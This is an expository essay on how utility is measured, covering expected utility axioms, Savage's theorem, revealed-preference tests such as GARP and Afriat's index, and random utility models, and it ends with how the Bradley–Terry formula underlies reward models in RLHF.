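Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a dinner, and a dinner to nothing. She says that a 40% chance of the holiday, and otherwise nothing, is exactly as good as the dinner for sure. If the holiday has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the dinner has a utility of 0.4.

We can now predict choices we did not ask her about. A 30% chance of the holiday has an expected utility of 0.3, so she should prefer the dinner. The table shows this prediction and one other on three scales: the original, the original multiplied by 100, and the original squared.

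| | Original scale | Multiplied by 100 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Dinner | 0.4 | 40 | 0.16 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% chance of the holiday | 0.3 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Prediction: dinner or 30% chance of the holiday? | dinner | dinner | 30% chance |
| 50% chance of the dinner | 0.2 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 15% chance of the holiday | 0.15 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Prediction: 50% chance of the dinner or 15% chance of the holiday? | dinner | dinner | holiday |

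Squaring the utilities keeps the three outcomes in order but gives the wrong prediction in both cases. It also contradicts her original answer that the dinner and a 40% chance of the holiday were equally good, because it gives the dinner 0.16 and the chance of the holiday 0.40. Multiplying the utilities by 100 leaves both predictions unchanged.

Her single answer determines how she should rank every lottery over these three outcomes. For instance, a raffle with a 20% chance of the holiday and a 50% chance of the dinner has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so she should consider it as good as getting the dinner for sure. If she doesn't, her preferences violate at least one of the axioms, or she doesn't treat the raffle simply as a set of outcomes with probabilities.

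The step from nothing to the dinner is 0.4, and the step from the dinner to the holiday is 0.6. Their ratio is two to three on any scale that the theorem allows, and these are the odds at which she would risk the dinner to try for the holiday.

Bernoulli would have explained her answer by saying that the dinner gives her 40% as much satisfaction as the holiday. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach, 0.4 is only a record of her answer, which may reflect how much she likes the dinner, how she feels about taking risks, or both.

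### Deriving probabilities as well

The agent in the dinner example knew the probabilities, but people usually don't know the probability that a business will succeed or that a candidate will win an election. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage extended the theorem to such cases by deriving both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

Bruno de Finetti had already derived probabilities from bets in the 1930s. He showed that an agent avoids every set of bets that is certain to lose money if and only if she values bets by their expected payoff under some assignment of probabilities. Mongin points out that this approach averages sums of money, whereas Savage's averages utilities.

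Savage described a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. States are the ways the world might turn out, such as which horse wins a race. Consequences are what the agent might get. An act, such as placing a bet, gives her a particular consequence in each state. She has preferences between acts, and she isn't told how likely the states are.

Savage's most important axiom is the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which both have the same consequence. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with a race between three horses. One bet pays $3 if the first horse wins, nothing if the second wins and $7 if the third wins. The other pays $3, $1 and $5. If an agent prefers the first bet, she should still prefer it when both bets pay $4 instead of $3 if the first horse wins. In Savage's own example, a businessman would buy a property if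 he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without waiting for the result.

Savage inferred probabilities from bets with the same prize. If an agent prefers a bet that pays $100 when the first horse wins to one that pays $100 when the second horse wins, she considers the first horse more likely to win. One of his axioms requires this preference to stay the same when the prize changes. Another requires her to rank consequences in the same order whichever state occurs.

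To turn "more likely" into numbers, he assumed that we can divide the states as finely as we like. For example, we could add a draw from 100 tickets that she regards as equally likely to win. If she is indifferent between a bet on the first horse and a bet that one of 30 particular tickets will win, her probability for the horse is 0.3. Once every event has a probability, each act is a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives the utilities.

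Savage's theorem says that, if an agent's preferences meet all his axioms, there are a probability P(s) for each state s and a utility function u such that she ranks acts by the average

P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + … ,

where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. (This is the form for finitely many states. His general version replaces the sum with an integral.) The utilities are unique except for their zero and unit, and there is only one set of probabilities that works with a utility function of this kind.

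### Belief and utility in different states

This uniqueness depends on using the same utility function in every state, so that $100 has the same utility whichever horse wins. That assumption may be reasonable for a horse race, but it often is not in other settings.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between getting $100 if she falls ill next year and getting $100 if she stays well. Savage's method assigns each event a probability of one half. But she may think her chance of falling ill is only one in four, and value money three times as much when ill because she would have medical bills to pay. If $100 is worth 2 units of utility to her when ill and ⅔ of a unit when well, the expected utility is ¼ × 2 = ½ for the bet on illness and ¾ × ⅔ = ½ for the bet on health. If the same adjustment applies to every other sum, the two descriptions predict the same choices in every bet on her health.

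Her preferences meet Savage's axioms on either description. The axioms require her to rank sums of money the same way whether she is ill or well, and she does, because she always prefers more money to less. They do not require a given sum to be worth the same to her in both states. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the preferences of anyone who satisfies the axioms. Even if she has definite beliefs, we cannot tell from her choices between acts whether Savage's probabilities match them.

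The result can even depend on the currency. Suppose that a pound will be worth one dollar if the first of two parties wins an election and two dollars if the second wins. Someone is indifferent between a bet that pays £100 if the first party wins and one that pays £100 if the second wins. If we treat a pound as worth the same to her in both states, she considers the parties equally likely to win. In dollars, however, the first bet pays $100 and the second pays $200. If we instead treat a dollar as worth the same to her in both states, and assume that her utility is proportional to the number of dollars, she gives the first party a two-thirds chance of winning and the second a one-third chance.

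Fishburn and Wakker show why separating probability from utility requires the extra assumption. Given the usual conditions of ordering and continuity, and at least three events that matter to the agent, the sure-thing principle alone guarantees only that we can assign each act a total V₁(f(s₁)) + V₂(f(s₂)) + …, with a separate function for each state. In the example of the sick woman, the function for illness gives $100 the value ½. This value is the product of a probability and a utility, but the principle does not determine what each of them is.

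One response is to ask the agent for more information. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* adds a second set of preferences, over imaginary lotteries whose outcomes combine a state with a prize. The woman might compare a 50% chance of being ill with $100 to a 60% chance of being well with nothing, where both lotteries otherwise give the same outcome. If both sets of preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree within each state, her probabilities become unique, except for states in which she finds all the prizes equally desirable.

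This solves the mathematical problem, but we cannot offer her a real choice between those lotteries because we cannot set her chance of falling ill. We would have to rely on what she says she would prefer. The choice between the descriptions makes no difference to predictions of how she will bet, but it matters when someone treats the probabilities as a record of what she believes or the utilities as a record of what she values.

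### How Savage won over Samuelson

Independence does not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list of axioms, which confused many readers. Fishburn and Wakker explain that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it without stating it. They mixed whole classes of equally ranked lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping a lottery for another of equal rank never affects the ranking of the mixture. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to adding masses, where swapping one object for another of equal mass doesn't change the total. Fishburn and Wakker object that experience has confirmed this for masses but not for lotteries. The first published statements of the axiom, by Marschak and by John Nash, appeared in the same issue of *Econometrica* in 1950.

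Paul Samuelson was one of the theory's harshest critics at the time. Moscati (2016) reports in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* that Samuelson wrote three papers against the axioms between mid-April and early May 1950. He then debated them by letter with Savage, Marschak and Milton Friedman, and by 1952 he firmly supported the theory.

Friedman and Savage had defended expected utility partly by using it to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Samuelson was unimpressed and replied that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short summary of Moscati's article, a sentence in one of Savage's letters finally persuaded Samuelson. Savage wrote that any sane person would prefer one action to another if it never has a worse consequence, whatever happens, and has a better one in at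 least one possible event.

The coin toss with the dinner shows how this supports independence. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets nothing whichever prize she chose. If it lands heads, she gets the dinner or the ticket with a 30% chance of the holiday, and she prefers the dinner, so choosing it is never worse and sometimes better.

Fishburn and Wakker give a slightly different account, in which Savage first persuaded Samuelson with an argument about bets that guarantee a loss, and Samuelson then found a reason he considered more convincing. They quote Samuelson's *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), where he recalled "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". Since only one outcome of a lottery can occur, he saw no reason why the others should affect its value. Savage had claimed with Friedman in 1948 that the theorem needed only a weaker condition,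 that a mixture of two lotteries be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. Samuelson convinced him that it needs independence in full.

Savage's argument is hard to resist if we count the ticket as a consequence of the coin toss, but a critic can insist that the only consequences are the holiday, the dinner and nothing. The ticket might win her the holiday, which she prefers to the dinner, so the dinner is no longer at least as good in every event. Savage's principle then doesn't settle which she should choose. Under a weaker principle, which still applies, she should prefer a lottery if it moves probability from worse outcomes to better ones. Mongin notes that some leading alternatives to expected utility satisfy this principle but violate independence.

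The disagreement is therefore about whether the value of a ticket can depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Samuelson thought it could not, because the agent never gets both outcomes. Critics reply that people can reasonably care about the whole range of possible results, and may value certainty for its own sake. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais supported this objection with a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. Defenders can answer that "nothing" and "nothing, after turning down a sure prize" are different outcomes, and that describing them fully would restore independence. But if they can redescribe the outcomes whenever someone violates the axiom, no choice will count against it, and the theory loses the predictions that made the numbers useful in the dinner example.

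## Utility as a summary of observed choices

When economists can't ask an agent how she ranks her options, they often have only a record of what she bought and what it cost. Between 1938 and 1982, Paul Samuelson, Hendrik Houthakker, Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian worked out what can be inferred about her preferences from such a record. They developed a test that can be applied to any list of purchases, and a method for constructing a utility function from any list that passes.

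### Samuelson's weak axiom

In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe Hicks and Allen's assumption of a diminishing marginal rate of substitution, other than that it leads to plausible patterns of demand. He thought arguments for it were either circular or ones many people would not accept. He wrote that even the most modern theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

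Samuelson proposed starting from purchases. If a buyer chooses bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, economists call x "directly revealed preferred" to y. Samuelson's main condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that y cannot then also be directly revealed preferred to x. So if she ever buys y, x must be too expensive for her at the time.

The weak axiom implies a form of the law of demand. In the earlier example, rice costs 2 a kilo, beans cost 3, and a buyer with 24 to spend chooses six kilos of rice and four of beans. Suppose rice goes up to 3 and we raise her budget to 30, just enough for her old bundle. If she now buys a different bundle when she could have bought the old one, the weak axiom implies that she could not have afforded the new one before. The new bundle costs 30 at the new prices and more than 24 at the old ones, so the price change adds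 less than 6 to its cost. Only rice has changed in price, by 1 a kilo, so the bundle must contain fewer than six kilos of rice. Samuelson derived this effect by assuming only that the two purchases are consistent, without the indifference curves that Hicks and Allen had used.

Later in 1938, in a passage that Stanley Wong quotes, Samuelson wrote that the theory built on this base "included all the elements of the previous analysis". Choices that satisfy the weak axiom fit a utility function when there are two goods, but may not when there are three or more.

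### Houthakker's strong axiom

Suppose a buyer shops for rice, beans and potatoes on three occasions. For each occasion, the table shows the prices, the bundle she bought, and what each of the three bundles would have cost.

| Bundle bought | Prices of rice, beans, potatoes | Kilos of rice, beans, potatoes | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
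| B | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

A shopper buys bundles A, B and C on three separate occasions. She could have afforded B when she bought A, C when she bought B, and A when she bought C. No two of these purchases violate the weak axiom. For example, A is directly revealed preferred to B, but A was too expensive when she bought B. However, if she always buys the bundle she likes best among those she can afford, and prefers having more, her preferences must form a cycle in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no utility function fits all three purchases.

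In 1950 Houthakker excluded such cycles with a condition on chains of purchases. A bundle x is revealed preferred to y if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x to y, as from A to C by way of B. The strong axiom requires that if x is revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y is not revealed preferred to x. Houthakker showed that, under some technical conditions, a buyer whose demand satisfies the strong axiom behaves as if she were maximizing a utility function.

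His proof uses her whole demand function, which specifies what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. No actual record of purchases is that complete. The strong axiom also rules out ties. Suppose someone values a kilo of rice and a kilo of beans equally, and each costs 1. She might buy two kilos of each one week, and three of rice and one of beans the next. She could have afforded either bundle both times, so she violates the weak and strong axioms, although the utility function x + y, where x and y are the kilos of rice and beans, fits her choices.

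### Afriat's theorem

Afriat solved both problems in 1967. His condition allows for ties by counting a preference as strict only when the bundle the buyer passed over was cheaper than the one she bought. The bundle she bought is then strictly directly revealed preferred to the other. The condition is that if x is revealed preferred to y, then y is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x. Afriat called it cyclical consistency, and Varian renamed it the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, in 1982. The buyer in the table violates GARP, but the buyer who treats rice and beans as interchangeable satisfies it because her two bundles cost the same.

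Let pₜ denote the prices at purchase t, xₜ the bundle bought, and pₜ·xₛ what the bundle from purchase s would have cost at those prices. According to Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, the following claims about a finite list of purchases are equivalent.

1. Some complete and transitive ranking fits the purchases. It places each bundle she bought at least as high as everything she could have afforded at the time, and there is always some bundle close to any given one that she would prefer to it.
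2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. We can give each purchase t a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

 uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

4. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function fits the purchases. "Concave" means that a mixture of two bundles always has at least the corresponding average of their utilities.

Without the second half of claim 1, the theorem would be trivial, because any record would fit a buyer who was indifferent between all bundles.

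In the inequality, uₛ and uₜ are the utilities of the two bundles. The expression in brackets is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of purchase t. λₜ converts money into utility and can be read as the utility of a little extra money at that purchase. If s was cheaper, the bracket is negative, so s must have a lower utility than t, the bundle she chose. If s was more expensive, it can have a higher utility, but by no more than the extra cost times λₜ. This limit reflects concavity, because each extra unit of money can add no more utility than the one before.

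Given these numbers, we can calculate the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) across all purchases t. A bundle she could have afforded at purchase t has a utility of at most uₜ, because the term in brackets is zero or negative. The inequalities guarantee that the bundle she bought has a utility of exactly uₜ, so no other bundle in her budget was better.

The hard part of the proof is showing that GARP guarantees that suitable numbers exist. Dziewulski and colleagues construct them one purchase at a time, calculating the next numbers from the earlier ones. In practice, a computer can look for them by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities like these.

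The theorem also bears on Samuelson's question about the rate of substitution. If any ranking of the kind in claim 1 fits a list of purchases, so does a concave utility function, for which the rate of substitution never increases along an indifference curve. So if we relax Hicks and Allen's assumption to let the rate stay constant, no finite list of purchases at fixed prices can refute it or establish that it holds for the buyer.

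### A pair of purchases that fails and a pair that passes

Suppose rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2, and a buyer chooses two kilos of rice and four of beans. The prices then reverse, and she chooses four kilos of rice and two of beans. She spends 10 each time, although the other bundle would have cost 8. Each bundle is strictly directly revealed preferred to the other, so the purchases violate GARP.

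Afriat's inequalities for this pair are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. So no single utility function of the kind in claim 4 explains both purchases. This doesn't prove that she is confused, since her tastes may have changed between the two purchases, or she may take a high price as a sign of quality.

Now suppose she buys six kilos of rice and two of beans at the first prices, and two of rice and six of beans at the second. She again spends 10 each time, but the other bundle would have cost 14 at the same prices, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂. We can satisfy them with u₁ = u₂ = 10 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. The recipe then gives the utility of x kilos of rice and y of beans as the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y.

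Many other numbers also work. If we raise u₂ to 13, the utility becomes the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y + 3, and the second bundle now ranks above the first. If we raise u₁ to 13 instead, the first ranks above the second. These functions represent different rankings, and we can't tell from the two purchases which ranking, if any, is hers.

The functions also make different predictions. If rice and beans both cost 1 and she has 8 to spend, the original function predicts four kilos of each. The second predicts 2.5 kilos of rice and 5.5 of beans, and the third predicts the reverse. GARP alone implies only that she will buy between two and six kilos of each. She could now afford either of her earlier bundles, so whatever she buys is revealed preferred to both. If the new bundle had fewer than two kilos of beans, it would have cost less than 10 at the first prices. Her first purchase would then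 be strictly revealed preferred to it, completing a cycle that GARP forbids. The same reasoning rules out fewer than two kilos of rice.

In a 1982 article, Varian showed how to check a list of purchases for cycles by computer. He also showed how to use a list with no cycles to put bounds on the buyer's indifference curves and on what she will buy at new prices, without assuming a formula for her utility.

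Economists have since found similar tests for narrower hypotheses. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that gives the exact condition for a finite list of portfolio choices to fit Savage's expected utility theory with a concave utility function. Economists can therefore use revealed preference to check observed choices against the theory of risk as well as against ordinal utility.

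### Measuring the size of a violation

A record of hundreds of purchases fails GARP if it contains even one inconsistent pair. In 1973 Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how far a record is from satisfying GARP. It compares bundles as if the buyer had spent only a fraction e of her budget. Lowering e removes comparisons in which the other bundle was only slightly cheaper than the one she bought. The index is the highest e at which no violation remains or, if there is no highest value, the level below which none does.

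In the pair that failed, the buyer spent 10 when the other bundle cost 8. At e = 0.9, the reduced budget is 9, so the other bundle still counts as cheaper and the violation remains. At e = 0.8, the reduced budget is 8, so neither bundle counts as strictly cheaper and the violation disappears. The index is therefore 0.8. For the three purchases in the table, it is 6/8, or 0.75.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of overspending. A utility maximizer who prefers more to less also spends as little as possible to reach her level of utility. If a buyer's index is 0.8, then under some well-behaved utility function, she could not have saved materially more than 20% on any purchase while reaching the same utility. Under every such function, she could have saved about 20% or more on at least one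 purchase.

The function xy illustrates the first half. It gives both bundles in the failing pair a utility of 8. At the first prices, the cheapest way to get that utility is four kilos of rice and two of beans, which cost 8, but she spent 10. The second half follows because any utility function must rank one bundle at least as high as the other. If it ranks the second at least as high, she overspent on her first purchase, because she could have bought the second bundle for 8. If it ranks the first at least as high, she overspent on her second purchase.

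Many empirical papers describe an index of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20% of her income. Echenique (2021, *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*) objects that "waste" implies she could have had the same welfare for less, but no utility function fits her choices, so it is unclear how welfare is being measured. The failing pair supports his objection. Under the utility function xy, she wasted 20% of her spending on each purchase, but other well-behaved functions fit her first purchase exactly and imply a loss of slightly more than 20% on the second, which is little more than 10% of her total spending.

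In Echenique's example, with the quantities multiplied by ten, a buyer gets four kilos of rice and eight of beans when rice costs 0.5 a kilo and beans cost 1. When the prices are reversed, she gets ten kilos of rice and no beans. She spends 10 each time. Her second bundle would have cost 5 at the first prices, and her first would have cost 8 at the second prices. She could have bought the same two bundles for 13 instead of 20, a saving of 35%, by buying each at the other's prices, but her index is 0.8. Ignoring one comparison is enough to break a cycle, so the index reflects only the weakest comparison, here 8 against 10.

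Echenique also doubts that researchers can use the index to judge which of two people is more rational. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two sets of tastes. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice seems much more consistent, yet Echenique gives a case in which both have an index of 0.8. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and Echenique recommends their wording, so they largely agree on what it means. The Alice and Bob example is a more serious problem for researchers who use the index to rank people.

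The index can also miss a violation. Andrews notes that it can equal 1 when GARP fails if one comparison in the cycle is an exact tie, because even a tiny reduction in the budget removes that comparison. An alternative measure is how much money a trader could make from the buyer's inconsistency. In the failing pair, a trader could buy each bundle for 8 when she doesn't want it and sell it to her for 10 when she does, making 4 from her total spending of 20. This measure is positive whenever GARP fails, but it can jump after a small change in what she buys.

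### Tests that are too easy to pass

Passing GARP is weak evidence of consistency if almost any purchases would have passed. In the last example of rice and beans, she has 10 to spend at each set of prices, and the two budget lines cross at 3⅓ kilos of each good. Her pair of purchases fails only if she buys less than 3⅓ kilos of rice when rice is cheap and less than 3⅓ kilos of beans when beans are cheap. Each condition covers a third of a budget line, so someone who picks a point on each line at random passes eight times out of nine.

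If she had 30 to spend at the second prices, the budget lines would not cross, and no pair of purchases could fail the test. On the second occasion she could afford anything she could have bought on the first, but any purchase that used up her second budget would have been too expensive on the first. Annual data have a similar problem, because incomes usually grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, report that Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford responded by estimating how spending changes with income and using the estimates to predict purchases on budgets that do cross.

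Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, measured how demanding a test is by simulating shoppers who spend their whole budget on randomly chosen bundles at the prices in the data. The test's power is the share of these shoppers who violate the axiom. For the two crossing budgets, it is 1/9, or about 11%. The idea of comparing consumers to people who choose at random on their budget lines goes back to Gary Becker in 1962, according to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022).

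A test's power to detect random choices can vary greatly with the experiment's design. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used budgets on which 99.9% of simulated random subjects fail GARP. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people consider decisions together or separately, random choices pass one test about 43% of the time and another about once in ten million tries.

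*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) shows that GARP usually becomes easier to satisfy as the number of goods grows. In its example with two budgets, 40/49 (about 82%) of all possible choices pass with two goods, and about 95% pass with three. If the number of purchases stays fixed and relative prices keep varying within limits, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. To violate GARP, a shopper must at some point spend disproportionately on goods that are relatively expensive at the time. When a random shopper divides her money among hundreds of goods, the expensive and cheap ones tend to balance out. Data on many goods can therefore provide a weaker test of consistency than data on two, unless there are many purchases to compare.

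One remedy is to subtract the share of random choices that pass from the share of real people who pass. If 95% of real shoppers passed the test with two crossing budgets, the theory would do only about six percentage points better than chance. *Are consumers rational* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2020) goes further and reverses the burden of proof. Its test assumes that a consumer behaves randomly unless the data show that she is approximately maximizing utility.

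Real people's choices often cluster, so budgets that cross where few people choose will detect few violations, even if they catch many simulated random shoppers. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also estimate power from the choices people actually make. They also ask how much the data or the budgets would have to change before a violation appeared. For the pair that passed, both budgets would have to be 40% larger before she could have afforded either bundle when she bought the other.

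### The case for stopping at choice

An economist can use a revealed-preference test whether or not she thinks preferences exist apart from choice. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) concludes that it is misleading to portray the young Samuelson as a committed behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility, though people often assume he thought preferences did not exist apart from choice. Moscati reviewed what Samuelson wrote about utility as a doctoral student at Harvard between 1936 and 1940, and found that he tried conflicting approaches at first but advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938.

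Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a much stronger defence of relying on choice in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), responding to economists who used psychology and brain science to challenge standard models. In their view, economists and psychologists ask different questions. Economists want to know how choices change with prices, incomes and other incentives, and their data are choices. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer point out that a physiological examination cannot measure someone's aversion to risk, which "can only be revealed through choice behavior".

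They then consider an economist who proposes a new theory because of psychological evidence. If the theory predicts different choices from the old one, economists can test it by observing choices. If it doesn't, it adds nothing to economics. Either way, the original psychological evidence plays no part in deciding whether to accept the theory.

By the same reasoning, brain science can't refute existing economic theories. Econlib (2006) discusses their example of an addict. A finding about the addict's limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion, can't falsify an economic model of addiction, because the model is only about what the addict chooses. Similarly, a scan showing that our buyer never compares x + 2y with 2x + y would not count against the function that fits her purchases, because nobody claimed that she calculates it. Buying one kilo of beans and seven of rice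 in the third budget would be evidence against the function, since that choice would violate GARP.

Gul and Pesendorfer accept that economists can take ideas from psychology, and their 2001 model of temptation shows how they think this should be done. In the model, people may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves cake, so that they don't have to resist the cake. The model expresses temptation through a choice between menus, which an economist can observe.

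They take the same approach to welfare, and oppose replacing the standard criterion, which is based on what people choose, with a measure such as happiness. But when choices violate GARP, there is no single ranking to use as the standard. A defender can look for a richer model that fits, perhaps one in which the buyer's choices depend on the season or on what else was on the menu. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib that they come close to making economics separate from psychology by definition, and philosophers have raised broader objections to identifying preferences with choices.

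## Utility inferred from how often an option is chosen

A buyer who picks different bundles from the same budget on different days fits a single utility function only if she ranks them equally. But people often vary their choices, and the proportions seem to be informative. A diner who orders fish rather than chicken 19 times in 20 seems to have a clearer preference than one who orders it 11 times in 20. Random utility models convert such proportions into utility values, and most AI developers who want a utility scale use these models.

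### Formulas for noisy choice

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that each option has a typical value to a person, u(A) for option A, and that a random disturbance raises or lowers this value on any particular occasion. She picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If the disturbances follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability that she picks A over B is

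P(A over B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / s),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two disturbances, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler formula in 1952. They gave each option a positive strength p, and made the probability of picking A equal to p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, we can write each strength as e raised to the power u, which gives

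P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(B) − u(A))).

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to larger sets of options, where the probability of choosing an option is its share of the options' total strength. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden showed that people follow Luce's rule if they maximize a utility with a random part that has a particular probability distribution. Economists have used his model to predict choices such as how commuters travel to work.

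The table shows the gap in utility that each formula infers from a choice rate. Thurstone's gaps are in units of s.

| How often A is picked over B | Gap, Bradley–Terry | Gap, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 1.17 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks one option over another 73% of the time has a utility gap of about 1 between them. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's is 2 higher than C's, so the person should pick A over C 88% of the time. The gaps add up and the ratios between them have meaning, so the scale looks cardinal.

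This scale measures utility gaps in units of the noise in the person's choices. Suppose she is tired and the noise doubles. She now picks A over B only 62% of the time, and the formula gives a gap of 0.5, although she values both options as before. The ratios between gaps also depend on the assumed distribution of the noise. The gap for a 99% choice rate is 4.6 times the gap for a 73% rate under Bradley–Terry, but 3.8 times under Thurstone.

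Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the usual rule by which language models pick their next word or word fragment is a random utility model of McFadden's kind. An operator can directly set the size of the random part, which is called the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the option with the highest score, and its choices reveal only a ranking.

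The same is true of a person who never wavers. The agent in the earlier example may always take the holiday over the dinner, and the dinner over nothing. Both inferred utility gaps are then infinite. We could infer from her choices between lotteries that the gaps are in a ratio of three to two, but we could not infer this from any number of repeated choices between sure outcomes.

### Savage's pony

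Baccelli and Mongin retell an objection to these models that Savage raised in a letter to Luce. A boy can have a pony, an ordinary bicycle or a better bicycle. He wavers between the pony and the ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and the better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he never hesitates to choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one.

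Suppose someone always picks a better bicycle over an ordinary one, but picks a pony over the ordinary bicycle only 55% of the time, and the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, each of the two 55% choices implies a utility gap of 0.20. The gap between the two bicycles should then be 0.40, which predicts that they pick the better bicycle over the ordinary one about 60% of the time, not every time. Thurstone's formula gives about the same prediction.

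Changing the formula so that a gap of 0.20 gives 55% and a gap of 0.40 gives 100% does not save the scale once we add a pony with a saddle. Suppose the boy slightly favours the saddled pony over the better bicycle, but still wavers between it and the ordinary bicycle. The saddled pony has the highest number, so he should pick it over the ordinary bicycle at least as reliably as he picks the better bicycle. No formula that makes choice depend only on the options' positions on one scale can fit these choices.

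The boy finds the bicycles easy to compare because one is an improvement on the other. A pony and a bicycle differ in many ways, so he wavers even when we improve one of them, as in the small-improvement test. A person with a preferential gap who has to choose may pick each option about half the time, and the formula will then imply that she is nearly indifferent. Luce and Patrick Suppes discussed the pony and bicycle example at length in 1965 and admitted that they could not fully accommodate it.

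Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that when choice rates come from a group of people, a 60% share for A may mean that everyone picks A with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. In a 2018 experiment on snacks, people picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61%. From the first two rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 88% for the third.

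KitKat and Fruit Snacks may be hard to compare, as the pony and the bicycle are. But Si shows that the choice rates also fit a population in which each person has a fixed ranking: 58% rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last, 23% rank Fruit Snacks first and M&M's last, and 16% rank Fruit Snacks first and KitKat last. In that case, the gap between two snacks reflects how many people prefer one to the other, not how strongly anyone prefers it.

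Disagreement between people can't explain every pattern of choices. If everyone has a fixed ranking, and 90% pick A over B and 90% pick B over C, then at least 80% must prefer A to C. A rate of 60% would mean that some people waver. But in the snack data and in a second experiment on judging images, Si found that disagreement alone explained the results better than difficulty of comparison did.

### From comparisons to a reward

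Developers of language models apply the Bradley–Terry formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models to give answers that people prefer. RLHF relies on comparisons because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a person can't give a paragraph a meaningful score but can reliably judge which of two is better. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* describes the resulting reward as generally a random utility model fitted to those judgments.

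1. People compare answers. A labeler sees a prompt and two answers, and marks the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model. This is usually a language model altered to produce a single number for each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that a labeler picks the first answer. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labelers' actual picks as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(pick). If the chosen answer leads by 1, this penalty is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the penalty is 1.31.
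3. Developers train the language model to increase its average reward. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A scale based on noise is suitable for predicting choices. But the third step averages the rewards over prompts and over the different answers a model might give, and this requires a scale whose gaps measure how much better one answer is than another.

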